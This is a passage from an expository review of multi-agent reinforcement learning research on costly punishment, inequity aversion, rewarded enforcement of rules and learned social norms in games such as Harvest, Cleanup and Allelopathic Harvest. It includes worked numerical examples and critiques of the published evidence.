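It is also unclear whether the envious agent gains by policing the others. It loses reward with each fine it imposes and spends time aiming, but it also gets a share of the apples that the others leave. A reviewer for the conference where the study appeared asked for the earnings of each type of agent in mixed groups, since evolution would favour whichever type earned more (NIPS, 2018). The paper reports results for whole groups, so the four selfish agents might be earning more than the one that polices them, which would make them second-order free-riders, or less,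 because of the fines.

Guilt brought only a small improvement in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it gives a noisy signal there, because who is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. An agent may get ahead by stripping a thin patch or by harvesting from a rich one, and it receives the same guilt penalty in both cases.

### Guilt in Cleanup

In Cleanup groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean large amounts of waste regularly, and the collective return was high. Envious groups cooperated no more than selfish ones, even though they had the same fining beam as in Harvest.

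The evidence that inequity-averse agents punish free-riders comes from envious agents in Harvest. Guilty agents solved Cleanup, and Hughes and colleagues state that they did so without punishment. The study's abstract can easily be misread as saying that inequity aversion causes agents to punish free-riders in both games, because it describes inequity-averse people as individuals who cooperate and "punish defectors", and then reports that the same idea promotes cooperation in several types of dilemma.

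The paper attributes the difference to Harvest requiring agents to refrain from something and Cleanup requiring them to do something. A fine discourages an agent from repeating what it was fined for. In Harvest that is nearly enough, because the apples can regrow if an over-harvester goes anywhere else or does nothing. In Cleanup, an agent fined for idling in the apple field can avoid the next fine by moving to another part of the field, keeping its distance from the agent that fined it, or standing still in a corner, and none of these cleans the river. Fines might push it to explore, but they don't make cleaning any more rewarding.

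Guilt makes cleaning more attractive because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by letting others catch up, and cleaning makes more apples grow for them. Hughes and colleagues expect agents to find this solution quickly by trial and error. But an agent can also stop being ahead by not eating, and Mohamed and colleagues found that agents did this when the guilt penalty was strong. The traces contribute to the problem because they record only what an agent has already eaten. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low trace even though it is about to benefit from new apples, so the agents in the field receive a larger guilt penalty than is warranted.

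Guilt also works only if enough agents have it. The supplement to the 2018 study shows why with a simplified model of a large group. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns c, a defector earns the larger amount d, and a share p of the group cooperates. The group's average is d − p(d − c), so a defector is ahead of the average by p(d − c). If guilt has weight β, the defector's payoff falls to

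d − βp(d − c),

which is less than c once βp is greater than 1. (The supplement uses the letter α for this weight.) With an effective weight of 2, for instance, cooperating becomes the better choice once half the group cooperates. Below that level a guilty agent still does better by defecting, because there are too few poor cooperators to feel guilty about. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents in Cleanup start out with several cooperators among them and agents in Harvest do not, which would be a further reason why guilt works in one game and not the other.

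### Delaying the intrinsic reward

Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system". Inequality appears as soon as one agent starts to gain at the others' expense, well before damage to the shared resource appears. If that is why the method works, the intrinsic reward should stop helping when it arrives late.

They tested this by delivering the same intrinsic reward after a delay. In Cleanup, delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return. In Harvest, delayed envy no longer raised the number of apples eaten, and the agents did not develop effective policing.

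The result fits the idea that selfish learners miss the benefits of deterrence because those benefits come too late. An envious agent benefits immediately from shooting an agent that is ahead, because a hit reduces the shooter's penalty at that step. A delay makes this benefit come late too. However, almost any reward is harder to learn from when it comes late, so the test shows that timing matters but not whether the agents needed a signal about inequality in particular or would have learned as well from another immediate signal.

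The relief also does not depend on deterrence, because the target's trace drops by 50 whether or not the target changes its behaviour. An envious agent would have just as much reason to fire at an agent that could not learn. Hughes and colleagues built in a motive to bring down whoever is ahead, and the agents learned when and how to use the beam for that purpose. Deterrence was a by-product, and it helped the group because over-harvesters in Harvest tend to be ahead.

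### One fine and its consequences

A worked example shows how strong this motive is and what might happen when the target is envious too. It leaves out guilt and uses made-up starting traces, but the weight (α = 5), the fine (50) and the fee (1, charged only for a hit) come from the 2018 study. Five envious agents are playing Harvest. One has just eaten well and has a trace of 8, while the other four have traces of 0. Each of the four is 8 behind the leader and level with the rest, so its penalty is 5/4 × 8 = 10 per step. One of the four now hits the leader.

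| Agent | Trace without the shot | Envy penalty without the shot | Trace after the shot | Envy penalty after the shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shooter | 0 | 10 | −1 | 3.75 |
| Each of three bystanders | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | 8 | 0 | −42 | 208.75 |

The shooter loses 1 to the fee and has an envy penalty of 3.75, because the fee puts it slightly behind the three bystanders. Its total loss is 4.75 instead of 10, so firing leaves it better off immediately. With these settings, a lead of just under 4 is enough to make a shot worthwhile. The bystanders do even better, since their penalty disappears and they lose nothing to the fee. Envy therefore gives every agent a private reason to punish, but each agent still does better if another one fires.

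The target has lost 50 in fines and now also loses about 209 per step, a penalty that fades only as its trace recovers. Eating an apple would improve its position by 6, counting both the apple and the reduction in envy. Hitting the shooter would improve it by 46.5 after the fee, and hitting a bystander would improve it by 47.75, because a bystander is one point further ahead than the shooter. The target therefore has a strong motive to fire at any agent above it, whether or not that agent fined it. In a group where everyone is envious, one fine could set off a series of others that mostly hit agents that broke no rule.

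This example illustrates the incentives in a single step and is not a result from the study. Agents that learn from longer sequences might hold back. If the target fired back, the original shooter would lose 50 and have an envy penalty of about 201, so a shooter that had learned to expect this would have reason to forgo a gain of 5.25. The supplement relies on such caution when it argues that policing agents will avoid firing at one another because of "the danger of retaliation", and that fines will therefore fall mainly on defectors. Its mathematical model of envy then assumes that defectors are hit harder.

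Hughes and colleagues report apples, returns and the timing of the harvest, but not who fired at whom, how often a fined agent fired back, or what proportion of the fines hit careful harvesters. The losses to fines show that agents fired often, but the firing could have been steady policing, feuds or both. The case of one envious agent among four selfish ones is easier to interpret, because a selfish agent gains nothing from another's loss and so has no comparable reason to fire back. That may be part of why a single envious agent was enough.

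### Later versions

Four of the comparisons by Mohamed and colleagues are close to a replication. They rebuilt the inequity-averse agent with PPO instead of A3C, chose its weights by tuning, and ran it eight times in each setting. The fining beam in their Harvest game has the same fee and fine as in the original game. All figures are collective returns, including any fines and fees.

| Game | Agents | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
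| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanup | 3 | 373 | 820 |
| Cleanup | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 313 | 345 |
| Harvest | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |

The Cleanup result held with three and five agents. With seven, the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. In the groups of three and seven, tuning set the weight on envy to zero and the weight on guilt to 0.03, close to the original 0.05. This supports the conclusion that guilt, rather than envy, produces the result in Cleanup.

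The Harvest result did not hold up. Mohamed and colleagues report that the inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The average of −1,935 has a margin of error of 4,576, which suggests that the runs differed widely. Eight runs would produce these figures if seven ended near zero and one ended at about −15,500, which would take roughly 300 hits per episode. On that reading, the agents usually harvested very little, but in rare runs they fined one another repeatedly and lost heavily. With nine agents, the average fell to −12,818.

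This result shows that envy can do far more harm than good. It does not refute the 2018 finding, because the group size, the algorithm and the agents' view of the map all differed, and every agent in the group was inequity-averse. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that envy does more harm in larger groups because each agent has more others to fall behind, but they did not test this explanation separately.

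*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022; online July 2026) used inequity-averse agents as a baseline in two-player versions of both games with the same fining beam. In Cleanup, all the agents fired a lot at first, when they were acting at random, but soon learned not to punish each other. Both inequity-averse agents ended up cleaning in only two of ten runs, compared with none for selfish agents, and the pair collected an average of 0.14 per step, against 0.12 for the selfish pair. In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair did slightly worse than the selfish pair, 0.43 against 0.49, and had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of the episode. The Harvest comparison is weak evidence because it used a single random seed.

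Demir and colleagues looked at a different weakness. In their version of Harvest, ten agents had a time-out beam, and apples were worth 1.5 to half of the agents and 0.5 to the rest. Agents in the 0.5 group fall behind even if everyone harvests with equal care. These agents built up such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues point out that comparing raw rewards can encourage agents to punish cooperators merely for earning more. They instead measured each agent's trace against the highest and lowest values that agent had reached so far. Together with a separate weight for each type of agent, this led both halves of the group to harvest more sustainably.

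### Visible rewards and built-in motives

All these calculations require agents to know what everyone else is earning. Jaques and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the inequity-aversion study, objected that agents that depend on seeing others' rewards cannot train independently. The information is easy to provide in a simulation. In the real world, a fishing crew may see its neighbour's catch but cannot directly observe how much that catch is worth to the neighbour.

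Two of the 2026 studies try to relax this requirement. The agents of Demir and colleagues learn another agent's trace only when that agent is in view, and otherwise rely on estimates from agents they can see. Mohamed and colleagues remove access to others' rewards entirely. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate the other agents' rewards from what they see and do. It also estimates their future success, so that an agent cleaning the river gets credit for the apples to come. In Cleanup with five agents, this raised the collective return from 964 to 1,353 and the poorest agent's return from 96 to 252. The agents still needed access to one another's observations and actions during training, and could see the whole map. When each saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares, as in the original study, agents without memory earned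 nothing. The predicted rewards were still accurate, but the estimates of future success were not.

Hughes and colleagues list other limits. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so nearly everyone in the group must be guilty for cooperation to last. Agents judge one another by past outcomes instead of expected ones, which causes problems when outcomes depend heavily on luck. The designer must also choose how many agents of each kind to include, and the right mix may depend on the game.

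A more basic objection is that the designer supplies the motive to punish. The envious agent in Harvest received an intrinsic penalty that it could reduce by fining others, and the researchers chose the penalty's weight because it gave good results. The agent did not discover that fining over-harvesters protects the orchard. The experiment therefore tests only whether agents that dislike being behind will learn to use a costly beam in a way that sustains a shared resource. They did learn this in Harvest under the original settings.

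Hughes and colleagues would accept much of this. Their stated aim is to find out which individual dispositions lead groups to cooperate, and they leave open whether learning agents could acquire inequity aversion through evolution. An older simulation offers some support for that possibility. In *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009), a population that began without cooperators or punishers evolved a high level of costly punishment in a public goods game, and a dislike of being at a disadvantage was sufficient to produce it. The model adds no envy term to the agents' utility, but it assumes that agents may punish in response to differences in contributions, so evolution only had to determine how strongly they reacted.

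## Agents rewarded for punishing rule-breakers in a foraging game

The envious agents in Harvest had an indirect reason to fine others, because a fine reduced their own intrinsic penalty. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents directly for punishing in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. In their foraging game, some berries are forbidden, and an agent that hits a rule-breaker with a fining beam gains more reward than it loses by firing. The reward arrives at once, so the agent benefits whether or not its target reforms. Because this gives agents a motive to punish from the start, the researchers can study how agents learn to hit the right targets, whether the targets then obey the rule, and whether punishment fades once they do.

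Köster and colleagues also asked whether a pointless rule could help agents that have to learn how to punish. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) define a "silly rule" as one that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person follows it, such as a dress code. In their simulation, silly rules that imposed little burden helped groups survive a false alarm about enforcement, because members had more occasions to see whether others would punish a violation. Those members were either punishers or non-punishers from the start, so they did not have to learn how to punish.

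### The game and the accounts of one hit

Each population has 12 agents with separate neural networks, and 8 of them, chosen at random, play in each 1,000-step episode. Berries of 24 colours grow so abundantly that the agents hardly compete for them. Eating any berry gives a reward of 4, but the pink ones are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating a pink berry, the agent gets a reward of only 1 from each further berry. Nothing on the screen shows that an agent is poisoned.

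Suppose an agent eats a berry every 10 steps (a made-up rate), and the one it eats at step 200 is pink. The poison takes effect at step 300 and reduces the reward from each of the remaining 70 berries by 3 points, for a total loss of 210 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is equivalent to about 11.5 points at the moment of eating, nearly three times the value of the berry, so the agent should still avoid pink berries. Credit assignment is difficult, though, because the agent eats about ten other berries before its rewards drop. The algorithm also trains on sequences of 100 steps, so the lower rewards fall outside the sequence in which the agent ate the pink berry, and only the critic's estimate of future rewards could connect the two.

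A rule can provide an earlier warning. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, it changes colour on the other agents' screens but not on its own. The mark stays until another agent hits it with the beam. Eating poison harms only the eater, so the punisher is never a victim of the offence, and all correct punishment is third-party.

| | Target has no mark | Target has a mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punisher's fee | −20 | −20 |
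| Payment to the punisher | 0 | +35 |
| Punisher's net result | −20 | +15 |
| Target's loss | −35 | −35 |
| Change in the group's total | −55 | −20 |

Hitting a marked agent is costly if only the immediate fee of 20 points is counted, but the payment of 35 points makes it profitable. The profit of 15 points is worth just under four berries, so a chase is worthwhile if the punisher misses no more than three berries in the time it takes. The group loses 20 points even when the punishment is correct, because the 35 points move from the target to the punisher and nobody receives the fee. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official declared the law and citizens could seize an outlaw's property without repercussions.

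The reward also removes the incentive to leave punishing to others. In the public goods game with fines, a bystander did better than the punisher. In the foraging game, the first agent to hit a rule-breaker gains from it and removes the mark, so an agent that holds back gets nothing.

Careless firing is still expensive. If an agent cannot tell marked targets from unmarked ones and a share p of its hits land on marked agents, its average result per hit is

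15p − 20(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. An agent that fires at random will lose reward unless most of the group is breaking the rules.

Köster and colleagues trained populations under three conditions. With no rules, no agent gets a mark, and the punisher loses 20 reward for every hit. With the "important rule", only the pink berry is forbidden. The "silly rule" condition also bans a harmless berry of another colour in the same way. They trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with rules.

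### Enforcement comes before compliance

At the start of training, the agents act at random and often hit others that have done nothing wrong. This misdirected punishment declines first, as expected, since the punisher loses 20 and the target loses 35 with each such hit. It declines fastest where there are no rules, because the agents never have a reason to hit anyone. As a result, the collective return, which includes all fees, fines and payments, rises quickly.

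Hits on marked agents increase steeply while agents learn to recognise the mark, chase its bearer and aim. Agents start to avoid forbidden berries only after this, and hits on marked agents decline as agents eat fewer of those berries.

Enforcement has to come first because a rule-breaker cannot see its own mark and can learn the rule only from losing 35 points some time after eating. Suppose it eats a berry every 5 steps. If others take 60 steps to hit it, it will have eaten about a dozen more berries, any of which might seem to be the cause. If they take 5 steps, it will have eaten only one more. Skilled punishers therefore make the rule much easier to learn, and they also make it more likely that breaking the rule is punished.

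Agents in the condition without rules never learned to avoid the poison. In both conditions with rules, agents soon spent less time poisoned than agents without rules did. After the initial learning, groups with rules also earned more in total, even though every correct hit reduced the group's total by 20 points. In the made-up example, the agent that ate one pink berry lost 210 points, so at that rate a group would still come out ahead if it took ten correct hits to prevent each poisoning.

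The number of hits probably falls because agents have fewer rule-breakers to punish, not because they have become less willing to punish them. Agents also eat fewer forbidden berries over the same period, and hitting a marked agent still earns 15 points late in training, just as it does early on. Punishers who get no reward may stop firing and let free-riding return, but in the foraging game, punishing earns points again whenever agents go back to eating forbidden berries.

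Agents that learn to punish accurately can later get worse at it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, plots misdirected punishment separately for each population. Some populations that had only the important rule learned to punish accurately but later went back to hitting many unmarked agents, and the group lost 55 points with each hit. No population with the additional pointless rule relapsed in this way. Köster and colleagues note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning but do not identify its cause.

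### What the pointless rule adds

Banning a harmless berry makes agents give up a good food and creates more offences, and each correct punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20. Early in training, agents with this additional rule ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more often than agents with one rule. Both numbers then fell faster and ended lower, although twice as many kinds of berry were forbidden. Agents with both rules also spent less time poisoned.

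The benefit for collective return was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups in each. Groups with the pointless rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons. The 2020 version suggests that better avoidance of poison does not bring a lasting gain in reward because enforcing a useless ban continues to reduce reward, and because the agents may avoid poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly in general.

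Köster and colleagues attribute the mid-training benefit to practice. More rules produce more rule-breakers, so agents get more chances to learn how to punish, and groups that punish well sooner also learn to avoid poison sooner. If this is right, populations with more early punishment should later spend less time poisoned. The correlation between the two was −0.79 across the 15 populations with only the important rule. With the pointless rule added, it was −0.39, which could easily be chance in a sample of 15 (p = 0.15). Those populations all punished a lot and avoided poison fairly well, and this smaller variation makes a correlation harder to detect.

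The strong correlation does not establish that punishment caused the avoidance, because a population whose networks happened to learn colours quickly might become good at spotting both marked agents and pink berries. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in a group is hard to disentangle, and they also tested agents individually. They saved copies of every agent at 20 points in training and put each copy in an empty room with a single object, either a berry or a marked agent. The copy had 30 steps to eat the berry or fire at the agent, without learning any further. The sooner it did so, the stronger its tendency to approach the object was taken to be.

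Agents trained with either one or two rules learned to avoid the pink berry, and those trained with the pointless rule also learned to avoid the harmless berry it forbade. The agents with two rules avoided poison more and were quicker to fire at a marked agent. These tests rule out the possibility that agents in the full game ate less poison only because others were chasing them. The correlations, −0.86 with one rule and −0.46 with two, were similar to those in the full game, and the weaker one was again not statistically significant.

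However, each data point in these correlations is an average over the 12 agents of one population, so the same pattern would appear if some populations learned everything faster than others. The rooms also never contained an unmarked agent, so they measure only how readily an agent fires at a marked one. The evidence that agents can tell marked from unmarked ones is the declining number of misdirected hits in the full game.

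The comparison between conditions is better evidence that the pointless rule helps, because the researchers decided which populations had it. But the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit requires a second rule or just more offences. Researchers could test this by keeping a single rule and making pink berries more common, although this would also poison more agents.

The 2020 version includes further experiments on when the benefit is largest. It tended to be larger with more players, perhaps because a punisher on a crowded map is closer to its target. It also tended to be larger with more colours of berry or a longer delay before the poison acted, both of which make the poison harder to identify without help. None of these trends was steady. In games with 6 to 10 players, for example, the benefit peaked at 8.

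### Why enforcement transfers between rules

The practice explanation works only if punishing violations of one rule teaches agents to punish violations of another. It does in this game, because a marked agent looks the same whichever berry it ate, the punisher chases and aims in the same way, and the reward is 35 in both cases. The punisher does not need to know which rule its target broke, or that there are two rules.

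Agents have to learn to comply with each rule separately. An agent that has learned to avoid pink berries still does not know which of the other 23 colours is forbidden. It has to eat the second forbidden berry and lose points, probably several times, to learn that rule. The pointless rule therefore helps agents obey the important one indirectly, by giving other agents practice at punishing.

This asymmetry depends partly on the game's design. If each rule had its own mark, agents would have to learn to recognise each mark, and less of the skill would carry over. Harvest and Cleanup have no marks. Recognising an agent that strips thin patches has little in common with recognising one that never visits the river, so practice in one game might not help much in the other, except with chasing and aiming.

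More recent work with language models supports the claim that compliance transfers poorly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a model-controlled newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. The newcomer could see other members' violations and sanctions. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 percent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 percent when it had to work out the rule and 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the rule, so most of the difficulty was in working out the rule. The models learned mainly from their own violations and much less from watching others, as the foraging agents presumably did.

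Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same kind. Training it to choose permitted actions raised its success rate from 0 to 2.0 percent. When the training also included judging whether other agents' actions broke the rule, the rate rose to 13.7 percent. This fits the idea that learning to spot violations can help an agent comply, but the gain is small, and the newcomers in NormGym could not punish anyone.

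### A paid punisher and a ready-made rule

In the foraging game, the designers chose which berries to forbid, the game detected every violation without error, and the reward for punishing rule-breakers made it worthwhile. The agents did not work out that poison is harmful and decide to discourage it. Köster and colleagues call the reward "exogenously determined and hefty". They fixed the rules so that they could study enforcement and compliance without also having to explain where rules come from. Because the game marks rule-breakers, agents can easily tell them from others, which would be harder if agents had to learn from one another what the group punishes. If the reward fell below the 20 that an agent loses by punishing, the study would also have to explain why any agent would punish at a loss.

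Köster and colleagues interpret the payment as either a material reward or the satisfaction of punishing wrongdoers. These two may affect people very differently. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) gave one participant $20 to keep or split equally with a second, and let a third take some of the first participant's money. When the third received a bonus for taking money, the first was less likely to share. Sharing fell as soon as people knew about the bonus, before anyone had punished them.

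Paid punishers in one of these experiments punished 72 percent of selfish decisions and 23 percent of fair ones, compared with 51 percent and 8 percent for unpaid punishers. Alam and Rai argue that payment harms cooperation mostly because people who know that a punisher is making money can no longer read the punishment as disapproval of selfishness. Cooperation largely recovered when the rules allowed punishers to take money only from selfish participants.

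The foraging game resembles that repaired version because it rewards hits on marked agents but not on others. Its agents also start without beliefs about a punisher's motives and respond only to the rewards that follow their actions. Paying people to punish can make them less willing to do it. *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* describes experiments in which a bonus cut participants' willingness to punish unfair offers nearly in half, although large enough payments restored it. The fact that rewarding punishment works with learning agents is therefore weak evidence that it would work with people.

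### No dilemma over berries

Unlike Harvest and Cleanup, the foraging game is not a sequential social dilemma, which requires a temptation to defect. An agent gains nothing in the long run by eating poisonous berries, whatever the others do. Berries are abundant, so eating the poisonous ones doesn't deprive other agents of food, and the game has no free-riders. The ban on these pink berries would not count as an important rule under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2018 definition, which requires that following the rule benefits somebody else.

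Fines can deter rule-breaking more easily in the foraging game than in Harvest, because they help an agent learn to avoid a choice that was already bad for it. In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch gets apples that would otherwise go to others, so the expected fine has to outweigh a real advantage. Groups that share a scarce resource may therefore need more punishment, and for longer, than the foraging agents did.

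The harmless forbidden berry is slightly closer to the commons problem. It is worth 4 points and has no ill effects, so the fine is an agent's only reason not to eat it. The agents learned to avoid it, which shows that fines from third parties can suppress behaviour that would otherwise earn points. But they gave up very little by obeying, since berries of other colours grew all around them.

The experiment's findings on third-party punishment are limited to the punishers' motives. The punishers keep a useful rule in force even though they gain nothing from a target's better health and lose a source of reward when everyone obeys. They do so because they are rewarded for punishing agents that break the rule. The mark ties punishment to what the target did, whereas envy in Harvest tied it to how much reward the target had collected.

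## Agents that learn whom the group punishes

The agents in the foraging game enforced a rule that their designers had written. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the rule emerges from the agents' own behaviour, which is mostly random at the start of training. The agents learn from the record of who zaps whom to predict what the group punishes, and they earn a small intrinsic reward for punishing the same things. Vinitsky and colleagues call this design the Classifier Norm Model, and published a journal version of the paper in 2023.

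Groups of these agents earned more than groups of ordinary learners in both games the researchers tried. However, some groups settled on a rule that suited none of their members, and cooperation decayed when agents kept updating their beliefs about what the group punishes indefinitely. In a 2026 test by other researchers, the agents ended up punishing everything.

### Public sanctions

An agent has a *sanctioning opportunity* whenever another agent is within range of its beam. If its next action is to zap that agent, this counts as a *disapproval event*. Any other action counts as an *approval event*, so even an agent that ignores a free-rider while eating berries counts as approving of it.

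Sanctions are *public* if every agent receives the record of all these events, including the ones it did not see. Each entry shows which agent had the opportunity to punish, which agent was in range, what the first agent saw then and whether it fired. The agents do not learn one another's rewards or policies, so the method avoids a main objection to inequity-averse agents, which need to know every other agent's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues have in mind self-driving cars from rival companies. The companies would not share their cars' reward functions, but every car could record when another driver, human or machine, honks.

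### The classifier and the reward for agreeing with it

Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network that takes a single frame of the agent's view, c, and outputs Ψ(c), the predicted probability that the group would disapprove. For M recorded opportunities, with z = 1 for a zap and z = 0 otherwise, training minimises

L = (1/M) · Σ [ −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ].

This loss is small when Ψ is close to 1 for frames that led to a zap and close to 0 for the rest.

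Zaps are much rarer than missed opportunities, so in practice each training batch samples 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps and averages the two sets separately. This gives both sets equal weight and changes the meaning of an output of 0.5. The best possible prediction becomes

Ψ(c) = (share of all zaps that follow c) / (share of all zaps that follow c + share of all non-zaps that follow c),

which is above 0.5 whenever zaps are more common after c than they are on average. Suppose agents zap at 2 percent of all opportunities but at 3 percent when the target is grey. A classifier trained on the raw frequencies would never predict a zap. The balanced one outputs about 0.6 for grey targets and so classes them as disapproved of. Vinitsky and colleagues do not spell this out, but it follows from their training method and helps to explain how small differences grow into rules.

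The intrinsic reward depends on whether the agent's own classifier agrees with the zap:

| Agent's action | Classifier's output | Intrinsic reward | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up with Startup Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zaps | 0.5 or more | +α | +0.2 | +1 |
| Zaps | Below 0.5 | −β | −0.4 | −2 |
| Does not zap | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, a berry in the first game is worth 1 or 2, and an apple in the second is worth 1. Because β is twice α, zapping adds to an agent's intrinsic reward only if its classifier agrees with more than two-thirds of its zaps. The model does not penalise second-order free-riders, since an agent that never punishes loses nothing. Instead, it gives each agent a private reason to punish, as the reward for punishing did in the foraging game.

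The study mentions no reward penalty for firing. An agent that fires cannot move in the same step and has to wait before it can fire again. Firing is therefore costly punishment only because it takes time, and the intrinsic reward may more than make up for that loss.

### One zap from start to finish

An agent's first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. A frozen target cannot dodge, which makes the second hit easier.

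Suppose agent A in Allelopathic Harvest has a grey agent, B, two squares in front of it.

1. A's classifier processes the current frame and outputs 0.7, a prediction that the group would disapprove of B.
2. A's policy network receives the next frame together with this prediction, reduced to a yes or no, and selects the zap.
3. The beam hits B, which freezes and now carries a mark.
4. A gets nothing from the game for this step but receives an intrinsic reward of 0.2.
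5. The event enters the public record, and all 16 agents' classifiers train on samples from that record.

If the output had been 0.3, A would have lost 0.4, but the public record would have been the same, because it shows who zapped whom but not why. An agent that zaps a rival to get at a berry therefore adds to the evidence that the group disapproves of agents that look like that rival. Agents in these games have the same selfish reasons to zap as the agents in Gathering. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may first learn a pattern as simple as zapping whoever is competing for a visible berry.

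### Two games with several ways to cooperate

Agents in Cleanup only have to get enough cleaning done, but in the two games used here they also have to agree on which kind of work to do.

Köster, McKee and colleagues introduced Allelopathic Harvest in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). In the version used for the Classifier Norm Model, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berry plants. Eight agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Each episode starts with an even mix of the three colours. Agents can change an unripe berry's colour with a planting beam.

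An unripe berry's chance of ripening at each step is 0.0000025 times the number of plants of its colour. A colour's total output is therefore roughly proportional to the square of its number of plants, so the field is most productive when it has only one colour. The table shows what this implies if agents eat berries as soon as they ripen, regardless of taste.

| Field | Berries ripening (one-colour field = 1) | Average reward per berry | Total reward on this scale |
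| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-third of each colour | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Half red, a quarter green, a quarter blue | 0.38 | 1.42 | 0.53 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All red or all green | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Groups face a *start-up problem* because planting achieves little until enough agents back the same colour. They also face a *free-rider problem*, because every agent would rather eat than plant. Köster, McKee and colleagues separated these problems in a larger version with 24 agents and five colours. Even when all agents preferred the same colour, ordinary learners stopped planting once that colour covered about 58 percent of the field. Beyond that point, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others.

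An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider. In a field that is nearly all one colour, there is little left to replant, so even willing planters would turn grey. Vinitsky and colleagues found that agents responded by rapidly recolouring berries, which kept them from looking like free-riders. The researchers stopped this by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour takes over. This shows that the agents' compliance closely follows the visible sign that others punish, whether or not the work is useful.

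Clean Up with Startup Problem is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one type outnumbers the other, and none grow if agents clean both types equally. (The growth formula in the appendix contradicts this if taken literally, because it keeps growth near its maximum whatever the agents clean.) Agents take on the colour of the pollution they last cleaned and turn grey if they eat 21 apples in a row without cleaning.

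### Higher returns without less zapping

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up with Startup Problem 10 times. They compared their agents with ordinary actor-critic learners that had the same beam but no intrinsic reward. With the Classifier Norm Model, the leading berry colour in Allelopathic Harvest came to cover more than half of the field on average, and agents in Clean Up concentrated more on one type of pollution. Collective return, which includes the fines but not the intrinsic rewards, rose in both games. They report the size of these gains only in graphs, and results varied widely between runs.

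The agents zapped one another about as many times in total as ordinary learners did in Allelopathic Harvest, and more in Clean Up with Startup Problem, so their higher earnings did not come from zapping less. Zapping may have increased only in Clean Up because an approved zap earned as much reward there as an apple, but only a fifth as much as an ordinary berry in Allelopathic Harvest.

Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the gain must come from how the agents used the beam. The steady number of zaps does not quite establish this, because only a second hit carries a fine, so the group could have lost less to fines if fewer of the zaps were second hits. But fewer fines would not explain why agents also planted and cleaned in a more coordinated way.

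For Allelopathic Harvest, the researchers also measured whom the zaps hit, which the earlier studies of Harvest did not report. They estimated how likely an agent of each colour was to get zapped, using Bayes' rule:

P(zapped | colour) = P(colour | zapped) · P(zapped) / P(colour).

The Classifier Norm Model increased the advantage of showing the dominant colour, both over being grey and over showing the second most common colour. An agent could therefore reduce its risk of punishment by starting to plant, and reduce it further by planting what most others planted.

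The comparison with grey agents has another possible interpretation. An agent turns grey by eating, so grey agents are often close to ripe berries, where rivals have selfish reasons to zap them. Competition for food explains less of the difference between two groups of planters. It is also hard to say whether punishing an agent that plants red in a mostly green field is misdirected, because the agent is doing its share of the work but breaking the group's rule about which colour to plant.

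It is also unclear whether these groups did better than they would have with no beam. In the 2020 version of the game, where a hit removed an agent for 200 steps, ordinary learners agreed on a colour more thoroughly when Köster, McKee and colleagues disabled zapping. All the ordinary learners in the later study had the beam, so its results show that the Classifier Norm Model improves on undirected zapping, which may itself have hindered the groups.

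### How an accident becomes a rule

At the start of training, agents zap more or less at random, so by chance they zap some kinds of target slightly more often than others. Suppose half of all sanctioning opportunities involve grey targets, and agents happen to zap 2.2 percent of those and 1.8 percent of the rest. A balanced classifier that captures this difference outputs about 0.52 for grey targets and 0.47 for others. The intrinsic reward depends only on which side of 0.5 the output falls, so even this small difference means that agents gain 0.2 for zapping grey targets and lose 0.4 for zapping others. They then direct more of their zaps at grey agents. The next batch of records contains a larger difference, the classifiers become more confident, and agents learn that planting keeps them safer.

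The same process can make the group drift towards planting blue if agents that plant red happen to get zapped slightly more than agents that plant blue. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes this as a "runaway bandwagon effect". The classifiers' accuracy levelled off sooner when the intrinsic rewards were on than when the classifiers had no influence, because the agents were adjusting their zapping to match the predictions.

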